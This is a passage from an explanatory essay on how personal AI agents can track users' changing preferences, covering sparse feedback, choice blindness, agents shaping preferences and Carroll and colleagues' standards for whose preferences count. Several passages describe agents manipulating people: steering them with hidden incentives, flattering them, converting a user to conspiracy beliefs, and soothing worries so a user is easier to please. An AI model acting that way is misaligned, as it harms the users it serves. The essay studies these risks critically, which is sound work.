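If these figures are right, the first 200 questions prevent 150 mistakes, the next 200 prevent 37.5, and the last 200 prevent about nine. At half a minute per question, a third question per task takes about 11 minutes of the person's time for each mistake it prevents.

This agent makes the five mistakes caused by switches however many extra questions it asks, but only because it never asks when it is confident. An agent that expects people to change should become less confident over time. Five switches in 1,000 tasks means a 0.5% chance of a switch per task. If the agent starts out certain and learns nothing further, it should be only about 90% confident after 21 tasks. It should then ask "Still tea?" if a mistake would bother Kate more than ten times as much as the question would.

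People may not mind such checks. Participants in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer them from chat history or demographics.

### Corrections that never come

The propositions assume that the person corrects every confident mistake and that the correction identifies the right action. Suppose Kate corrects only one mistake in ten, at random. The agent then makes an average of ten mistakes per switch instead of one, so five switches lead to about 50 mistakes if the switches are far enough apart.

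The agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from her silence. If it is 90% sure that she wants tea and assumes she always complains about a wrong drink, it will become certain after she accepts tea once without comment. But if she complains about a wrong drink only one time in ten, ten silent acceptances should raise its confidence to just 96%.

Real users give chatbots little feedback. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, only 3.89% of which contained feedback. Many of the others probably gave users nothing to correct, so this figure doesn't show what share of mistakes people corrected. The researchers interviewed 16 regular users and traced the lack of feedback to four barriers, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Another 20 people gave more frequent and better feedback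 with an interface designed to lower these barriers than with ordinary ChatGPT.

Some mistakes are invisible to the person. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A junk message in the inbox is easy to see and delete, but someone may never learn that the filter hid a real message. Similarly, Kate can see that her agent has brought tea, but not that it declined a dinner invitation because she used to dislike going out on weekdays. An agent could reduce this problem with a short weekly list of what it declined or discarded.

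People can also overlook a mistake they are looking at. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot answers and explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and participants reported only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it was factually wrong.

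These texts were unfamiliar and shown without the alternative beside them, so Kate would presumably notice tea in place of coffee, but she might well miss a changed sentence in an email. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from pupil measurements and behaviour that many people in such experiments detect the swap but don't report it. The agent gets no correction whether Kate misses a change or notices it and says nothing.

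### Vague and mistaken corrections

When people do give feedback, it is often as brief as "wrong", which doesn't tell an agent what to change. Results are mixed on how useful such feedback is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on it improved a model's results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that revisions based on real users' feedback fixed the users' complaints 16% to 27% more often than revisions made without it, though automatic judges often missed the improvement. Both results could be right, because a complaint can help an agent fix the current answer without revealing a lasting preference.

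Corrections can also be mistaken, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF has no specific method for this. If Kate says "I never drink tea" on a bad morning, the agent may revise a correct note. It should do what she asks straight away but be slower to change its notes. Asking whether she means just today or from now on can prevent a long series of mistakes.

### When the agent causes the change

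An agent also affects the behaviour it learns from. Suppose Kate likes two cafés equally, and her agent preselects the same one every morning. On 60% of mornings she is in a hurry and accepts the suggestion, and on the others she picks at random. She will go to the preselected café 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the agent ignores its own influence, it will infer that she strongly prefers that café.

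The agent can test whether she prefers one café or is just following the suggestion by recording which café it preselects and occasionally preselecting the other. If she then goes to the other one 80% of the time, the agent was only measuring the effect of its own suggestions.

Over time, the habit may become a real preference. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. This can happen even if they didn't make the choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people who didn't notice that their choice had been swapped for the option they rejected later liked that option more than before.

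An agent may influence a person's preferences less if it is open about its role. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people came to like randomly assigned options more when they believed they had chosen them, but not when they believed a computer had. It may therefore be safer for an agent to say "I picked this café" than "Here's your usual".

A conversation can also shift what people care about, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Those who had talked to a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social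 ones than the readers did, a difference of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, the difference had almost disappeared. An agent that asks about someone's priorities right after such a conversation could record a temporary shift as a lasting value.

Agents can also influence people in harmful ways. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested agents with hidden incentives to steer people towards worse options. Participants rated these agents about as highly as neutral ones, so a person's good opinion of an agent doesn't protect them from manipulation. An agent may also learn to please people without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk to several models, including some trained on preferences that the same people had given two years earlier. Participants preferred the trained models, which were also more flattering and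 more likely to try to build a relationship with the user.

### Which version of the person should the agent serve?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, the assistant could follow either her original instruction or her new one.

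In their model, the value of an action depends on the person's state of mind *θ*, which the agent's actions can change. The total value of a series of actions is

Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the agent's action. Ordinary models have only one *R*, but here someone has to decide which *θ* should do the scoring.

Suppose Bob's agent can show him conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If the agent scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, three steps total +100, so the agent converts him.

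Scoring by Bob's original preferences would protect him. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the agent learned his preferences, the agent would try to keep him believing in them, even if he began to have doubts. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a different problem. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

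Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find an objection to each:

| Whose preferences count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the agent for making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the start | Can block a genuine change of mind, or make Derek a poet |
| The person's at the end | Excuses any influence that the person later approves of |
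| Those the person would have developed without the agent | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the agent able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Allows clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One privileged set, such as what the person would want on reflection | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
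| All those the person could come to have, if each favours the agent's plan over doing nothing | Often rules out every plan except doing nothing |

For many errands, the choice of standard hardly matters. Every version of Alice would want a refund for a duplicate charge, so even the last, cautious standard allows the agent to request one. The standards conflict over the fast food, where some versions of Alice would object no matter what the agent did.

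Reflection looks like a good way to settle such conflicts. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes that a language model guide people through a dialogue that turns their values into concrete preferences. It cites research in which reflecting on trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable. But the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment also helped people reflect, and they shifted people's priorities without recommending anything. What a person wants after reflecting may therefore depend partly on who or what guided the reflection.

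*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging how a person's preferences develop over time, including whether the person endorses the changes on reflection and whether the changes are free of manipulation. Endorsement alone is a weak test. In a second version of Alice's story, the assistant soothes her worries about her health because this makes her easier to satisfy, and she ends up truly content with her unhealthy diet.

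A personal agent can get better evidence by asking how to handle a change of mind before it happens. When Alice first tells it to refuse fast food, it can ask whether it should refuse, remind her of her reasons, or place the order if she later wants a burger. She may change her mind about that too, but she will have answered before the agent has had much chance to influence her answer.
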